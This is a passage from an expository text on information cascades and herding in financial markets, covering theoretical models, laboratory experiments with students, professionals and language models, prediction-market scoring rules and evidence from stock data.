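The last column shows how much she must value going from certainly unskilled to certainly skilled in her clients' eyes, in the same units as the asset. As the belief approaches 1, the profit from selling vanishes, but the damage to her reputation grows, because she will almost certainly turn out to have been wrong. A reputational motive of any size therefore eventually outweighs the profit. Dasgupta and Prat proved that for any *β* below 1, the price always stays inside a band that excludes both 0 and 1.

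The width of the band depends on how much managers care about reputation. If reputation is worth 0.1 in the example, managers follow their signals up to a belief of about 0.98. Above that, some managers with bad news buy, and from about 0.99 all of them do. The price then stops moving, and it is on the wrong side about 1% of the time. If managers instead care about almost nothing but reputation, and a few nearly infallible ones work among many who know next to nothing, the lower edge of the band can be almost one third. Even a worthless asset then never trades much below 0.33.

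Managers keep trading throughout this cascade, and when it is optimistic they all buy, even those who expect to lose money. Stronger career concerns also narrow the spread and make prices steadier, because orders carry less information. An observer who judged the market by its liquidity and price stability would think it had improved.

Even without the assumption that all informed traders care only about profit, some of them may. If a few private investors with the same signals trade alongside the managers, the price converges to the true value, but slowly. Suppose one in ten informed arrivals in the example is such an investor and all the managers conform. The odds on the true value then take about 3,900 arrivals to rise tenfold, compared with about 45 if every informed trader followed her signal.

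The argument also needs clients who see individual trades. Dasgupta and Prat think this is plausible for corporate pension plans and hedge fund clients, but less so for ordinary savers in mutual funds. In support, they cite Richard Sias, who found that American institutions tended to buy the shares that other institutions had bought in the previous quarter, and Massimo Massa and Rajdeep Patgiri, who found less conformity among fund managers whose pay depended more on profits. Sias's pattern could also arise if institutions react to the same news at different speeds. Massa and Patgiri's finding is more direct evidence of the motive, although managers with different contracts may differ in other ways too.

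### When people choose the moment to act

In all these markets, each trader has one chance to act and cannot wait to see what others do. Chari and Kehoe dropped this restriction in *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) and developed the idea in *Financial Crises as Herds* (Kehoe and Chari, 2003; journal version 2004). They had in mind events such as sudden flows of money into and out of developing countries, where investors decide when to move as well as whether to move.

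Each investor owns a project that pays off only if the economy is in a good state and she puts in a fixed amount of effort. She can put in the effort, sell the project to a dealer, buy a second one, or wait. In each round, one investor receives a signal, and a few others trade for personal reasons. Waiting lets investors learn from others' orders but slightly reduces what a project pays.

Suppose the effort costs 1, a project pays 2.1 in the good state and nothing in the bad one, and the two states are equally likely. Orders carry as much information as in the fund managers' market, so a purchase multiplies the odds of the good state by 1.38. Investing at once is worth 0.05 on average. Waiting one round and investing only if somebody buys is worth about 0.11, so people without a signal wait.

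Now one person buys. The belief rises to 0.58, and investing is worth 0.218. If everybody could wait and watch the orders for up to two more rounds, waiting would be worth about 0.247, ignoring the small cost of delay. But an investor who expects all the others to invest now will have no orders to watch, and with many investors she is unlikely to receive a signal herself, so waiting would only cost her money. All the uninformed therefore invest together after a single purchase, which may have come from somebody with no information. They are wrong 42% of the time. Even if the state is bad, this rush happens in about 62% of cases, given enough rounds.

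In the opposite cascade, traders abstain. In the example, once sales outnumber purchases by three, the belief that the state is good is 0.275, and even good news would not make a project worth the effort. The price of a project drops to zero and informed traders stay out. In 27.5% of these cases, the state is good and no one discovers it. Chari and Kehoe found that when people move in a fixed order, only this pessimistic cascade can still occur once there is a market price. The optimistic cascade becomes possible again when people can choose when to act.

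The price cannot prevent either cascade because it covers only part of the decision. The price of a project changes with every order, but the effort needed to make the project profitable stays fixed, as in the adoption queue. Décamps and Lovo point out that the cascade concerns the choice to invest, and that if people kept trading projects, their orders would continue to reveal information. In the equilibrium that Chari and Kehoe describe, people stop trading once they have invested, so the price does not reflect what they learn later. The no-cascade theorem assumes a fixed order of arrival and traders who decide only whether to trade.

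Chari and Kehoe obtained a similar result for people who can choose how much to invest. When people move in a fixed order, this freedom makes their choices more revealing, as Banerjee had conjectured, and rules out the optimistic cascade. When they can also choose when to invest, the uninformed can again all invest too soon.

They also considered whether people could avoid the problem by telling one another their signals. With a fixed order of moves, nobody has a reason to lie, so sharing signals works. But if the first few to invest earn a higher return, somebody who learns late that the state is probably good gains by reporting bad news, because it keeps the others out while she invests.

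## Laboratory tests with people and language models (from 2005)

Market records rarely show whether people trade as these models assume. If ten funds buy the same share on the same day, they may be copying one another or reacting to the same news, and outsiders can't see what each fund privately knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the private signals, so can see who acted on them.

### A market with coloured chips

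In *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market*, Cipriani and Guarino (2005) built such a market with 216 students in New York and London. An experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether an asset was worth 100 or 0 lire, an invented currency. If it was worth 100, the students drew from a bag of 70 white chips and 30 blue ones. If it was worth 0, the proportions were reversed. A white chip was therefore good news that was right 70% of the time, as in the running example. Twelve students took turns in random order. Each drew a chip outside the room, put it back, returned and said aloud whether they would buy one unit, sell one or not trade. An assistant wrote every decision and price on a blackboard, so later traders could see these but not the earlier chips.

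A second experimenter played the dealer and quoted a single price, with no spread. The price was the asset's expected value, assuming everybody so far had followed their chip. It started at 50 and rose to 70, 84, 93 and 97 as the lead of purchases over sales grew from one to four. It fell in the same way when sales led, and an abstention left it unchanged. The market needed no noise traders because the experimenters covered the dealer's losses.

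Avery and Zemsky's theory predicts that everyone follows their chip at this moving price. If the price is fixed at 50, everyone should ignore their chip once purchases and sales differ by two. The students played ten rounds, and Cipriani and Guarino discarded the first three as practice. They also tested a moving price with the earlier decisions hidden, and a market in which two students set the prices. The table covers the moments when purchases and sales differed by at least two.

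| Chip and decision | Fixed price | Moving price | Moving price, history hidden | Students set the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip against the trend: traded with the trend | 52% | 12% | 24% | 21% |
| Chip against the trend: did not trade | 26% | 42% | 33% | 34% |
| Chip against the trend: followed the chip | 22% | 46% | 43% | 45% |
| Chip with the trend: traded against the trend | 0% | 19% | 10% | 24% |
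| Chip with the trend: did not trade | 1% | 18% | 25% | 23% |
| Chip with the trend: followed the chip | 99% | 63% | 65% | 53% |

The moving price nearly eliminated imitation. Even when neither side led, 10% of decisions at the moving price went against the chip, so the 12% in the table is hardly more than the usual rate of mistakes. At the fixed price, the share rose from 5% without a lead to 52% with one. If people had been copying what they saw, hiding the history should have reduced trading with the trend, but it didn't. But each version had only four groups, so the experiment could not statistically distinguish 12% from 24%.

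The theory predicted the rest of the students' behaviour less accurately. At the moving price, only 65% of all decisions followed the chip, while 22% were abstentions and 13% were trades against it, some of them contrarian.

Abstentions became more common as the price became more extreme. They made up 16% of decisions when the numbers of purchases and sales differed by at most one, 22% when they differed by two or three, and 33% when the gap was larger. The payoffs help to explain this. At 65 lire to the dollar, trading on a chip of either color had an expected profit of 31 cents at the opening price. When purchases were four ahead, buying on a white chip had an expected profit of less than 3 cents, and the buyer stood to lose about $1.49 if the asset was worthless. Cipriani and Guarino doubt that plausible risk aversion can account for the abstentions, and suggest that students paid attention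 to the largest possible loss. If so, traders can stop trading as their informational advantage shrinks, even when trading is free.

Final prices were on average 12 lire from the full-information price, the price if everybody had followed their chip. The gap was below 10 lire in 61% of rounds and above 30 in 14%. Contrarians and abstainers made prices move too little, whereas herding would have pushed them towards 0 or 100, perhaps the wrong one.

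### Six thousand people online

Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets: An Internet Experiment*, ran a similar market with 6,419 people, more than 40% of whom had or were pursuing a doctorate. Each person made three decisions, usually in three different groups of 20. One of two assets, A or B, would pay 10 and the other nothing. The two prices always added up to 10, so buying B was a bet against A. In the main version, A had a 55% chance of paying 10, and each person received a private tip that was right 60% of the time. A computer played the dealer.

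Once again, people rarely imitated one another. In almost every version, a run of identical choices just before a person's turn had no significant effect on that person's choice. But people followed their tips in only 50% to 70% of cases, although in theory they always should have. When they could abstain, they did so 19% of the time.

In the groups that had to buy one asset or the other, about 85% of those with a tip for A bought it when it was cheap, but only about 50% did when it was expensive. In comparison groups where both assets were free, 75% followed their own tip, although only about 60% would have done so if everyone had reasoned correctly. People thus relied too much on their private information when there was no price and too little when there was one.

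Prices moved too little as a result. The final price differed from the full-information price by more than 20% in 75% of the groups that had to choose an asset, and in 82% of those that could abstain. The average gap widened over the 20 decisions. Drehmann and colleagues suggest that Cipriani and Guarino's prices came closer to the full-information price partly because their groups stopped after 12 decisions.

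### Whether the dealer is to blame

The dealer in both experiments assumes that every buyer had good news. If some purchases are mistakes, the dealer moves the price too far, and trading against the trend can make sense.

For example, suppose tips are right 60% of the time, and people follow them only 65% of the time and otherwise do the opposite. A purchase of A is then only about 1.13 times as likely when A is the winner as when B is, but the dealer assumes a ratio of 1.5. After five more purchases of A than of B, the dealer charges 9.0 for A. Given the orders, the price should be only 6.9, and even someone with a tip for A should value it at 7.7 and buy B.

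The profits partly support this explanation. Among people who had to choose an asset, those who acted as contrarians at extreme prices gained 0.9 on average, and would have lost the same amount by following their tips. In the groups that could abstain, contrarians lost money on average. Over all prices, people who followed their tips earned more in both kinds of group. Physicists followed the theory more often than psychologists but earned less, because psychologists more often traded against an extreme price. Earnings varied so much between people that this comparison is only suggestive.

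In the chip experiment, allowing for other students' mistakes never justified herding, but it justified all contrarian trades at leads of six or more, 57% of them at leads of four or five, and none at leads of two or three.

Both teams also changed the dealer. Cipriani and Guarino had two students set competing prices. After the first purchase, the students raised the price by an average of 13 lire, compared with 20 under the pricing rule, but after the second and third they moved it by slightly more than the rule would have. Traders behaved much as before, and final prices were an average of 17 lire from the full-information price.

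Drehmann and colleagues programmed the computer to expect people to follow their tips only 65% of the time. People then do best by following their tips at every price, but only 68% did so. In 89% of these groups, the final price was more than 20% away from the full-information price. The revised rule was not necessarily worse, because a correct dealer moves the price less when each order is weak evidence, and cannot recover information that people didn't act on.

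Distrust of other people's reasoning cannot explain all the errors either. In some groups, everybody could see all the earlier tips, and the dealer based the price on those tips. Only 65% of these people made the right decision, which was to follow their own tip. Of the 80 who made this kind of decision three times, 30% were right every time and 6% were never right, which is close to what we would expect if everybody had a 65% chance of being right each time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for a split between rational traders and noise traders, and everybody seems to be a noise trader some of the time.

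A dealer who updates by formula probably helps the market more than it harms it. In *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) had eight people trade an asset over nine periods, with a new signal after each of the first eight. When the signals were private, prices did not aggregate them at all and settled on norms the group had developed.

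### Trading costs in the laboratory

Transaction costs should make things worse, since even a small fee eventually keeps every informed trader out. At the prices in the chip experiment, for example, a fee of 5 lire would make trading unprofitable for students with white chips once there had been three more purchases than sales, and for all students once there had been four more.

Cipriani and Guarino tested this prediction in their 2008 experiment on trading costs. No-trade cascades occurred when the theory predicted them, but a smaller share of subjects irrationally traded against their private signals than in a market without costs. The two effects roughly offset each other, and the cost had no significant effect on how well the price reflected the subjects' information.

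The offset is possible because wrong-way trades move the price in the wrong direction and also make every other order less credible. In the chip experiment, 65% of students follow a 70% signal, 13% trade against it and the rest abstain, so a purchase is only 1.73 times as likely when the asset is valuable as when it is not. If a cost turned all the wrong-way trades into abstentions, the ratio would rise to 2.33. The average order flow would then be as informative as before even if the share of students following their signals fell from 65% to about 34%.

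A transaction cost probably discourages wrong-way trades in particular, because it gives people who are unsure a reason not to trade. Cipriani and Guarino's 2005 study contains similar evidence from an additional version in which students quoted separate bid and ask prices. The students chose wider spreads than the theory predicts. Contrarian trades fell to 10% of the relevant cases, and abstentions rose to 35% of all decisions.

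This balance may not last in a longer market, because mistakes slow learning down while a no-trade cascade stops it. Over thousands of rounds, a market without costs could keep recovering from its traders' errors, while the price in a market with costs would stay where informed trading ended. The experiment therefore shows that a trading cost need not harm a market early on, when mistakes are common and the price is still far from its stopping point.

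### Finance professionals

Students playing for a few dollars may not trade the way professionals do. To test this, Cipriani and Guarino (2008; journal version 2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, recruited 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London and divided them into four groups of eight.

They also changed the procedure so that, in each period, every participant stated what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A computer then picked one person and one signal and carried out that decision. A person who gives the same answer for both signals is ignoring the signal, so an experimenter can tell directly whether somebody is in a cascade.

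The professionals first traded in a market where the price moved after every trade and everybody knew that the value had changed. They seldom herded, but some acted as contrarians. They chose the right trade for both signals in 46% of answers. They followed one signal and abstained on the other in 20%, made the same trade whichever signal they got in 19%, abstained on both in 12%, and made errors such as selling on good news and buying on bad in 3%.

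These figures count pairs of decisions, which makes them look worse than the students'. When each signal is counted separately, the professionals followed it about 65% of the time, abstained 22% of the time and traded against it 13% of the time, the same as the students.

The professionals then traded under event uncertainty. The dealer assumed only a 15% probability that the value had changed, and therefore that most orders came from noise traders. Under the price rule, two purchases raise the price from 50 to only about 58. An informed trader with bad news then values the asset at about 69, so they should buy. Cipriani and Guarino found that contrarian trading disappeared and that there was more herding than before, though less than Avery and Zemsky's theory predicts.

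The results also help answer the objection about small stakes. One lira was worth 33 British pence to the professionals and about one and a half US cents to the students, yet both groups made mistakes at the same rate. In the internet experiment, some participants could expect about €14 an hour, as much as a very good student job paid, while others had almost nothing to gain. This difference had no significant effect. The 267 McKinsey consultants in that experiment did not behave significantly differently from the other participants.

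These experiments still differ from real markets in two ways. Each person can trade only one unit, once per round, so those who understand the game best cannot trade more than the others. And people who lose money stay in the experiment, whereas a trading firm might dismiss them.

### What a dozen trades can show

In the theory, prices converge as the number of trades grows without limit, but the longest of these human experiments had only 20 decisions per group. That is too few for convergence even with perfect traders. If twelve people pooled signals that were each correct 70% of the time, they would be 99% sure of the truth in only about half of all cases.

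Short experiments can still test the main step in the argument, that orders remain informative when the price is extreme. The internet data suggest that they remain weakly informative. When A is expensive, about half of the people with a tip for A buy it. If those with a tip for B mirror the behaviour at low prices, about 15% of them buy A too. A purchase of A is then about 1.24 times as likely if A is the winner than if B is, but each order carries only about a seventh of the information it would if everybody followed their tip. Under these assumptions, a dealer who knew how people behaved would keep learning, but roughly seven times more slowly.

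Few groups reached extreme prices, so the experiments cannot show what happens when prices imply a 99% probability. In the chip experiment, people abstained more and more often as prices became more extreme, throughout the observed range. If people with good and bad news eventually behaved alike, learning would stop even without a fee.

### Language models as traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who work at the US Federal Reserve, gave the professionals' task to four large language models from 2024 and early 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each group consisted of eight copies of one model. Each copy received the experiment's instructions, the history of trades and its own earlier answers, and then stated what it would do with each signal and why.

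The table compares the average of the four models with the human professionals.

| Answer to the two signals | Professionals, value has changed for certain | Models, value has changed for certain | Professionals, event uncertainty | Models, event uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one, abstains on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
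| Abstains whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Errors | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The models never herded in either market. When they made the same trade for both signals, they always traded against the trend. Their behavior varied widely, with Llama 3 following both signals in 98% of its answers in the first market and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 37%.

Hansen and Lee conclude that there may be fewer bubbles caused by herding if investors rely more on such models, though they call this speculative. The models' written explanations support a less favourable reading. In nearly two thirds of them, the model ignored earlier trades and valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one. In one group, the price had fallen to about 15.5 after repeated sales, and two copies chose to buy even after a blue signal because 15.5 was less than 30.

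This mistake can account for most of the results. Under event uncertainty, the price stays close to 50, so a trader who values the asset at 70 or 30 always follows the signal. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of those cases, but the models did not herd in any of them. When the price was fixed at 50, they followed the signal more than 99% of the time, although ignoring it would have been right in 38% of cases. When the price moved quickly, it soon rose above 70 or fell below 30, and the models became contrarians or abstained.

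If everybody reasoned this way, the price would not converge to the truth. Once good signals outnumbered bad ones by two and the price had risen to 84, the asset would look overpriced whatever the next signal was, and everybody would sell. A dealer who understood this would learn nothing from the sales and leave the price at 84. The price would get stuck on the wrong side of 50 in 15.5% of cases, the same rate as in the adoption queue with a fixed price. Llama 3 was the exception among the four models, as it seldom valued the asset from the signal alone in its explanations.

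Hansen and Lee found that the models behaved much the same when told to act as a professional trader who maximises profits for a firm, or as a perfectly rational agent who uses all available information. Changing the reward from nothing to a million pounds per lira also made little difference. Telling the models in each period whether it was best to follow the signal or the herd did change their behaviour, but this tests whether they follow advice, not whether they can work out when herding is optimal. With this prompt, the models herded in 47% of their answers under event uncertainty, although herding was optimal in 82%, and Nova Pro still never herded. The average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 lire.

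Signal colours also affected the models' answers. Green for good news and red for bad gave about the same results as white and blue. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the share of answers that followed both signals fell from 61% to 20% in the market where the value had certainly changed. With these colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good news every time. Llama 3 often remained optimistic after a green signal, even when its explanation correctly described green as bad news. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, gave similar answers with either colour scheme. Hansen and Lee expect people to make similar mistakes but had no human data on this.

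The comparison with people is also limited because eight copies of one model tend to make the same error at the same time, so they don't act as independent traders. Human errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out.

Another problem is that the models' training text may well have included the experiment's design and its solution. The studies by Cipriani and Guarino had been in print for about 15 years, and the London laboratory was mentioned in the first sentence of the prompt. Two results are partly reassuring. A model that recalled the literature should have known its most famous result, that people should ignore their signals after a lead of two when the price is fixed, but none of the four models acted on it. The models also didn't herd when Hansen and Lee extended the event-uncertainty market from eight periods to 20.

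But exposure could also have taught the models something simpler, that traders should follow their signals. This is the published prediction when the price moves, and it is close to what the models did everywhere. A market with a new structure, where following the signal is often wrong and there is no published solution, would distinguish recall from reasoning better than new colours or a longer game.

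## Returning traders and costly information (from 2012)

In most of the markets described so far, traders don't consider their future trades, and they get their information for free. Real investors usually trade repeatedly, and they spend money or time to get much of their information, for example by hiring analysts or subscribing to data services. Either fact could stop prices from converging to the truth, and economists noticed the problem with costly information first.

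### Why prices must stay slightly wrong

If an asset's price revealed everything anyone knew about it, nobody would pay for information they could get from the price for free. But if nobody paid for information, the price would reveal nothing, and anyone who bought some could profit from it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, used this paradox to argue against the efficient markets hypothesis, the claim that prices fully reflect all available information. They argued that prices have to stay wrong by just enough to cover the cost of gathering information.

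In their model, traders can learn part of an asset's return at a cost, and the rest is unknowable. Traders start out alike, and each chooses whether to pay. They then all trade at a single price, and those who didn't pay try to work out from it what the others learned. They can't do so exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or a small supply.

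In equilibrium, those who pay and those who don't are equally well off. The share of the learnable variation that the price fails to reveal is then

(*e*²ᵃᶜ − 1) / *n*

where *c* is the cost of the information, *a* measures people's dislike of risk, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unknowable part. Surprisingly, the amount of noise in the supply doesn't matter. More noise makes the price less revealing at first, but this makes information more valuable, so more people pay for it until the price is as revealing as before.

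Suppose *a* and both variances equal 1 and information costs 0.05. The price then fails to reflect 10.5% of the learnable variation. If the supply per person has a standard deviation of 0.1, 29% of people pay for information, compared with 58% if it is 0.2. At a standard deviation of 0.1, cutting the cost to 0.01 raises the share of people who pay to 70% and lowers the share of learnable variation that the price fails to reflect to 2%.

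Without noise, there is no equilibrium if information is cheap enough that someone would buy it when no one else has. If anyone did buy it, the price would reveal what they had learned, and they would have been better off not paying. As the noise approaches zero, so do the number of people who pay and the amount of trade. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore expected very informative markets to be thin.

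### A dealer who pays for better forecasts

In this model, as in the dealer's market, informed traders profit at the expense of others. Someone who wants a good forecast can instead pay for it directly. The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule for this purpose, and companies such as Ford and General Electric have used it in internal markets.

A sponsor posts an opening forecast of an asset's value, say 0.50. Traders take turns, and each may replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the true value is known, each trader receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast's score is the negative of its squared error.

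For example, a trader who thinks the asset is worth 1 with probability 0.7 moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70. She gains 0.16 if the value is 1 and loses 0.24 if it is 0, so her expected gain is 0.04. If she exaggerated and moved it to 0.80, her expected gain would be only 0.03. The rule is equivalent to an automated dealer whose price rises as people buy. Moving the forecast to 0.70 has the same payoffs as buying 0.4 units at an average price of 0.60.

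Each trader receives her forecast's score minus the score of the forecast before it, so the sponsor pays only for the total improvement from the opening forecast to the last one. If the opening forecast is 0.50, the sponsor pays at most 0.25, however many people trade.

### Why a returning trader may hide what she knows

A trader with a single turn does best by giving her honest forecast, but a trader who will trade again may do better by waiting. Suppose two coins each land heads 60% of the time, and a security pays 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The opening forecast is 0.52, the probability of a match. Two traders each see a different coin. The first trader moves, then the second, then the first again.

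The first trader expects the security to pay 0.60 if she sees heads and 0.40 if she sees tails, so an honest forecast reveals her coin. The second trader then knows the security's value and corrects the price completely. She earns about 0.01 on average and he earns 0.24. If she instead leaves the forecast at 0.52, he learns nothing from her. He has only one turn, so he forecasts honestly and reveals his coin. She then makes the final correction and earns the 0.24 herself.

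If he believed her forecasts, she could do even better by lying. Suppose she has tails and forecasts 0.60. He concludes that she has heads and moves the price to the wrong extreme, and she earns 1 for correcting it. She loses only about 0.03 on average by lying. But he can work this out too, so he cannot simply believe her forecasts.

In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) showed that the temptation depends on how the signals are related. If the signals are independent once the value is fixed, like the 70% signals in the running example, the only equilibrium under a logarithmic scoring rule is for everybody to forecast honestly as soon as they can. Such signals partly repeat each other, so a trader who waits finds that others have already earned much of the reward. If the signals are independent of each other but jointly determine the value, like votes in an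 election, honest forecasting is not an equilibrium, and with unlimited turns no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

### Separable securities

The price may still converge in the end. Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012) considers any finite number of forward-looking, risk-neutral traders. It shows that the price converges to the value implied by their pooled information, in every equilibrium and from every starting belief, if and only if the security is separable.

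A security is non-separable if, under some belief about the possible states of the world, every trader's estimate of its value equals the same price whatever they have seen, even though the security may turn out to be worth something else. Otherwise, it is separable.

The matching coins show how this can fail. Suppose the coins are fair. Whether the first trader sees heads or tails, the other coin matches hers with probability one half, and the same is true for the second trader. At a price of 0.50, neither expects to gain by moving it, so it stays there forever. Yet both know that the security is worth either 0 or 1, and they could find out which by showing each other their coins.

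Traders in this market pay no fees and use all the useful evidence they have. Heads is equally probable whether or not the coins match, so a single coin has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Avery and Zemsky's proof of convergence excludes this case because it assumes that somebody's estimate differs from the price whenever the price is wrong.

A security that pays 1 only if both coins are heads is separable. A trader who sees tails knows that it is worthless, while one who sees heads thinks that it may still pay, so no price can equal both of their estimates unless everyone already knows the value.

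Ostrovsky also gives a test that doesn't require checking every possible belief. At a given price, the test assigns a positive or negative number to each thing each trader might see, then adds the numbers for what the traders actually see. The security is separable if, for every price, some choice of numbers makes this sum positive whenever the security is worth more than the price and negative whenever it is worth less. For the security that needs two heads, +1 for heads and −2 for tails works at any price between 0 and 1.

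The matching coins example fails the test at a price of 0.50. The two traders' numbers for heads must have a positive sum, and so must their numbers for tails, so the sum of all four is positive. But each trader's number for heads plus the other's number for tails must be negative, so the sum of all four is also negative, which is impossible.

Many ordinary securities are separable. For example, a company's shares are separable if one trader knows the value of half the company and another knows the value of the other half. So is any security whose value rises with the sum of the traders' signals, or equals their highest, lowest or median signal. The security is also separable when traders have the 70% signals, because the pooled estimate depends only on the surplus of good news over bad. With a finite number of such traders, the price converges to that pooled estimate, which lies strictly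 between 0 and 1.

### Why bluffing cannot last

The proof uses an imaginary outside observer who sees every forecast and knows the traders' strategies but has no private information. Her beliefs are a martingale, so they settle. If they settle while she is still unsure of the security's value, separability implies that some trader can expect to gain at least a fixed amount by correcting the price, whatever the price is. Because the observer's beliefs have almost stopped changing, that trader has this opportunity turn after turn.

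But the sponsor will never pay out more than a fixed total, so the gains still to come must shrink towards zero. At some point, correcting the price now earns the trader more than she could get later by hiding her information, so she corrects it. The observer's beliefs therefore cannot settle while any doubt about the value remains. An observer who updates correctly cannot become certain of a wrong value, so the observer ends up certain of the right one. The price must then converge to that value, since otherwise even someone without private information could profit by correcting it.

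Ostrovsky proved the same result for a market with noise traders and dealers who expect to break even. In that market, the limit on what noise traders can lose replaces the limit on the sponsor's payments.

The theorem doesn't specify how long convergence takes. Chen and colleagues suggested paying traders less for later corrections, which reduces the reward for bluffing. They showed that the price then approaches the fully informed price at an exponential rate.

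The theorem also assumes that traders can work out what others' forecasts imply. In Galanis (2026), *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, language models traded only separable securities. The median market's probability for the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier settings but only 0.5 in the hardest, which required more steps of reasoning about what others knew.

The price of a non-separable security may fail to converge only when traders start with particular beliefs. If the coins land heads 60% of the time, for example, honest forecasts reveal how they landed, as shown above. Ostrovsky found that under a market scoring rule, the price of any security converges from almost every starting belief if traders don't randomise their forecasts. He left open what happens if they do.

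### When traders can buy more information

Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, let Ostrovsky's traders buy a further signal before each forecast. They replace separability with a weaker condition that depends on the signal cost *κ*. A security is *κ* separable unless, at some belief, all traders agree on a price, the security's value is still uncertain, and no trader finds any signal worth buying. Every separable security meets this condition, and so do some non-separable ones.

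Galanis and Mikhalishchev proved that the price converges to the true value in every equilibrium, from every starting belief, if and only if the security is *κ* separable. The argument follows Ostrovsky's, except that when all traders agree on a price but the value is uncertain, the fixed gain comes from buying a signal.

In one example, a security is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. One trader knows whether the value is odd or even. The other knows whether it is an extreme (0 or 3) or a middle value (1 or 2). Both always estimate 1.5, so the price stays there if signals cost too much.

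As the cost of a signal falls, the first to buy one is a trader who knows that the value is 0 or 3, since she has the most to gain from narrowing it down. Even a weak signal moves her forecast away from 1.5, so the other trader infers that the value is 0 or 3. He already knows whether it is odd, so he now knows the exact value. If her forecast stays at 1.5, he infers that the value is 1 or 2 and again knows which. A small purchase reveals information that the traders already had. Once the cost falls below a threshold, the market's forecast becomes exactly right, while the average of the two traders' separate forecasts improves only gradually.

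For the matching coins, however, no positive cost is low enough to guarantee convergence. Suppose either trader can pay 0.01 to find out whether the coins match. With independent fair coins, this information is worth 0.25 under the quadratic rule, so somebody pays and the price becomes correct. But suppose the coins are linked so that they match 99.5% of the time, with heads and tails still equally common. Both traders then estimate 0.995 whatever they see, and the information is worth only 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.005. Nobody pays, and the price stays at 0.995 even in the one case in 200 where the security is worthless. At a cost of 0.001, the same thing happens if the coins match 99.95% of the time.

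The price can get stuck so close to 1 because two heads and two tails pay the same amount. A trader with heads is almost sure of two heads, one with tails is almost sure of two tails, and both estimates are close to 1. Suppose two tails paid 0.90 instead, and the two kinds of mismatch paid 0 and 0.05. Any price that everybody agreed on would then be between 0.05 and 0.90. At any such price, a trader who knew that the security paid either 1 or 0 would value learning which at more than 0.047, so the price could not get stuck if the signal cost 0.04. Galanis and Mikhalishchev proved more generally that if a security pays a different amount in every state, its price converges once signals are cheap enough, whatever the traders know at the start.

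They conclude that almost all securities aggregate information when learning costs little, but the exceptions can include most prediction-market contracts, which are bets that pay 1 or 0. In the paper's framework, a state describes what people know as well as what happens, so such a bet usually pays the same amount in many states. Its price can then get stuck at any positive cost of learning if the traders' information fits together as in the coin example.

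### Learning costs and trading costs

A cost of learning, like a cost of trading, stays fixed while the value of another signal shrinks. Suppose the informed 40% in the running example arrive without a signal, and each can buy a 70% signal before deciding whether to trade. If nobody else buys one, there is no spread, and at a public belief of *π* the signal is worth 0.8*π*(1−*π*). If it costs 0.05, nobody buys it once the belief is above 0.933 or below 0.067. With a trading fee of 0.05, informed trading continued up to 0.959. The learning cost stops informed trading sooner because traders pay it before they know whether the news will be worth trading on.

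But a cost of learning doesn't stop people from using what they already know. In Galanis and Mikhalishchev's market, revising a forecast is free, so the price of a separable security converges however expensive new signals are. A fee on each revision could prevent this. Under the quadratic rule, a trader's expected reward is the square of the gap between her estimate and the current forecast, so with a fee of 0.01 she would not correct a gap smaller than 0.10.

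## Evidence from stock exchanges and prediction markets (from 2014)

Stock exchanges do not record traders' private signals, so cascades are very hard to detect in their data. Many earlier studies looked for clustering instead, and found that fund managers in some markets bought the same shares more often than chance would explain. But clustering alone does not show whether the managers imitated each other or reacted to the same news.

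Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, addressed this by building a complete model of a trading day and fitting it by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the recorded orders most probable. This method cannot recover any individual's signal, but it estimates how many traders are informed and how accurate their signals are. With those estimates, one can calculate at any moment which signals would lead a rational trader to buy or sell.

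### Herding in one company's shares

Cipriani and Guarino applied a multi-day version of Avery and Zemsky's market with event uncertainty to Ashland Inc., a company listed in New York. In the model, everybody is a noise trader on days without news. The data cover all 252 trading days of 1995, with about 90 trades a day.

Busy days suggest good news if purchases exceed sales and bad news if sales exceed purchases, while quiet days suggest no news. The quiet days show how often noise traders trade. The surpluses on busy days show how many informed traders there are and how often they are right. The sequence of orders also matters, because a run of purchases can start herding, while the same purchases spread through the day might not.

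According to the estimates, news occurred on 28% of days. On those days, 42% of arriving traders were informed, and their signals pointed the wrong way 39% of the time. Signals were bounded, with a maximum likelihood ratio of about 2.6, close to the 7/3 in the running example. Earlier estimates had assumed that informed traders knew the value exactly, which the Ashland data clearly reject.

In 30% of trading periods, some informed traders with bad news would have herded by buying, and in 37%, some with good news would have herded by selling. On days with news, however, an average of only 2% of informed traders would have herded by buying and 4% by selling. The share who would have herded by buying was above 10% on 7% of these days, and the share who would have herded by selling was above 10% on 11% of them.

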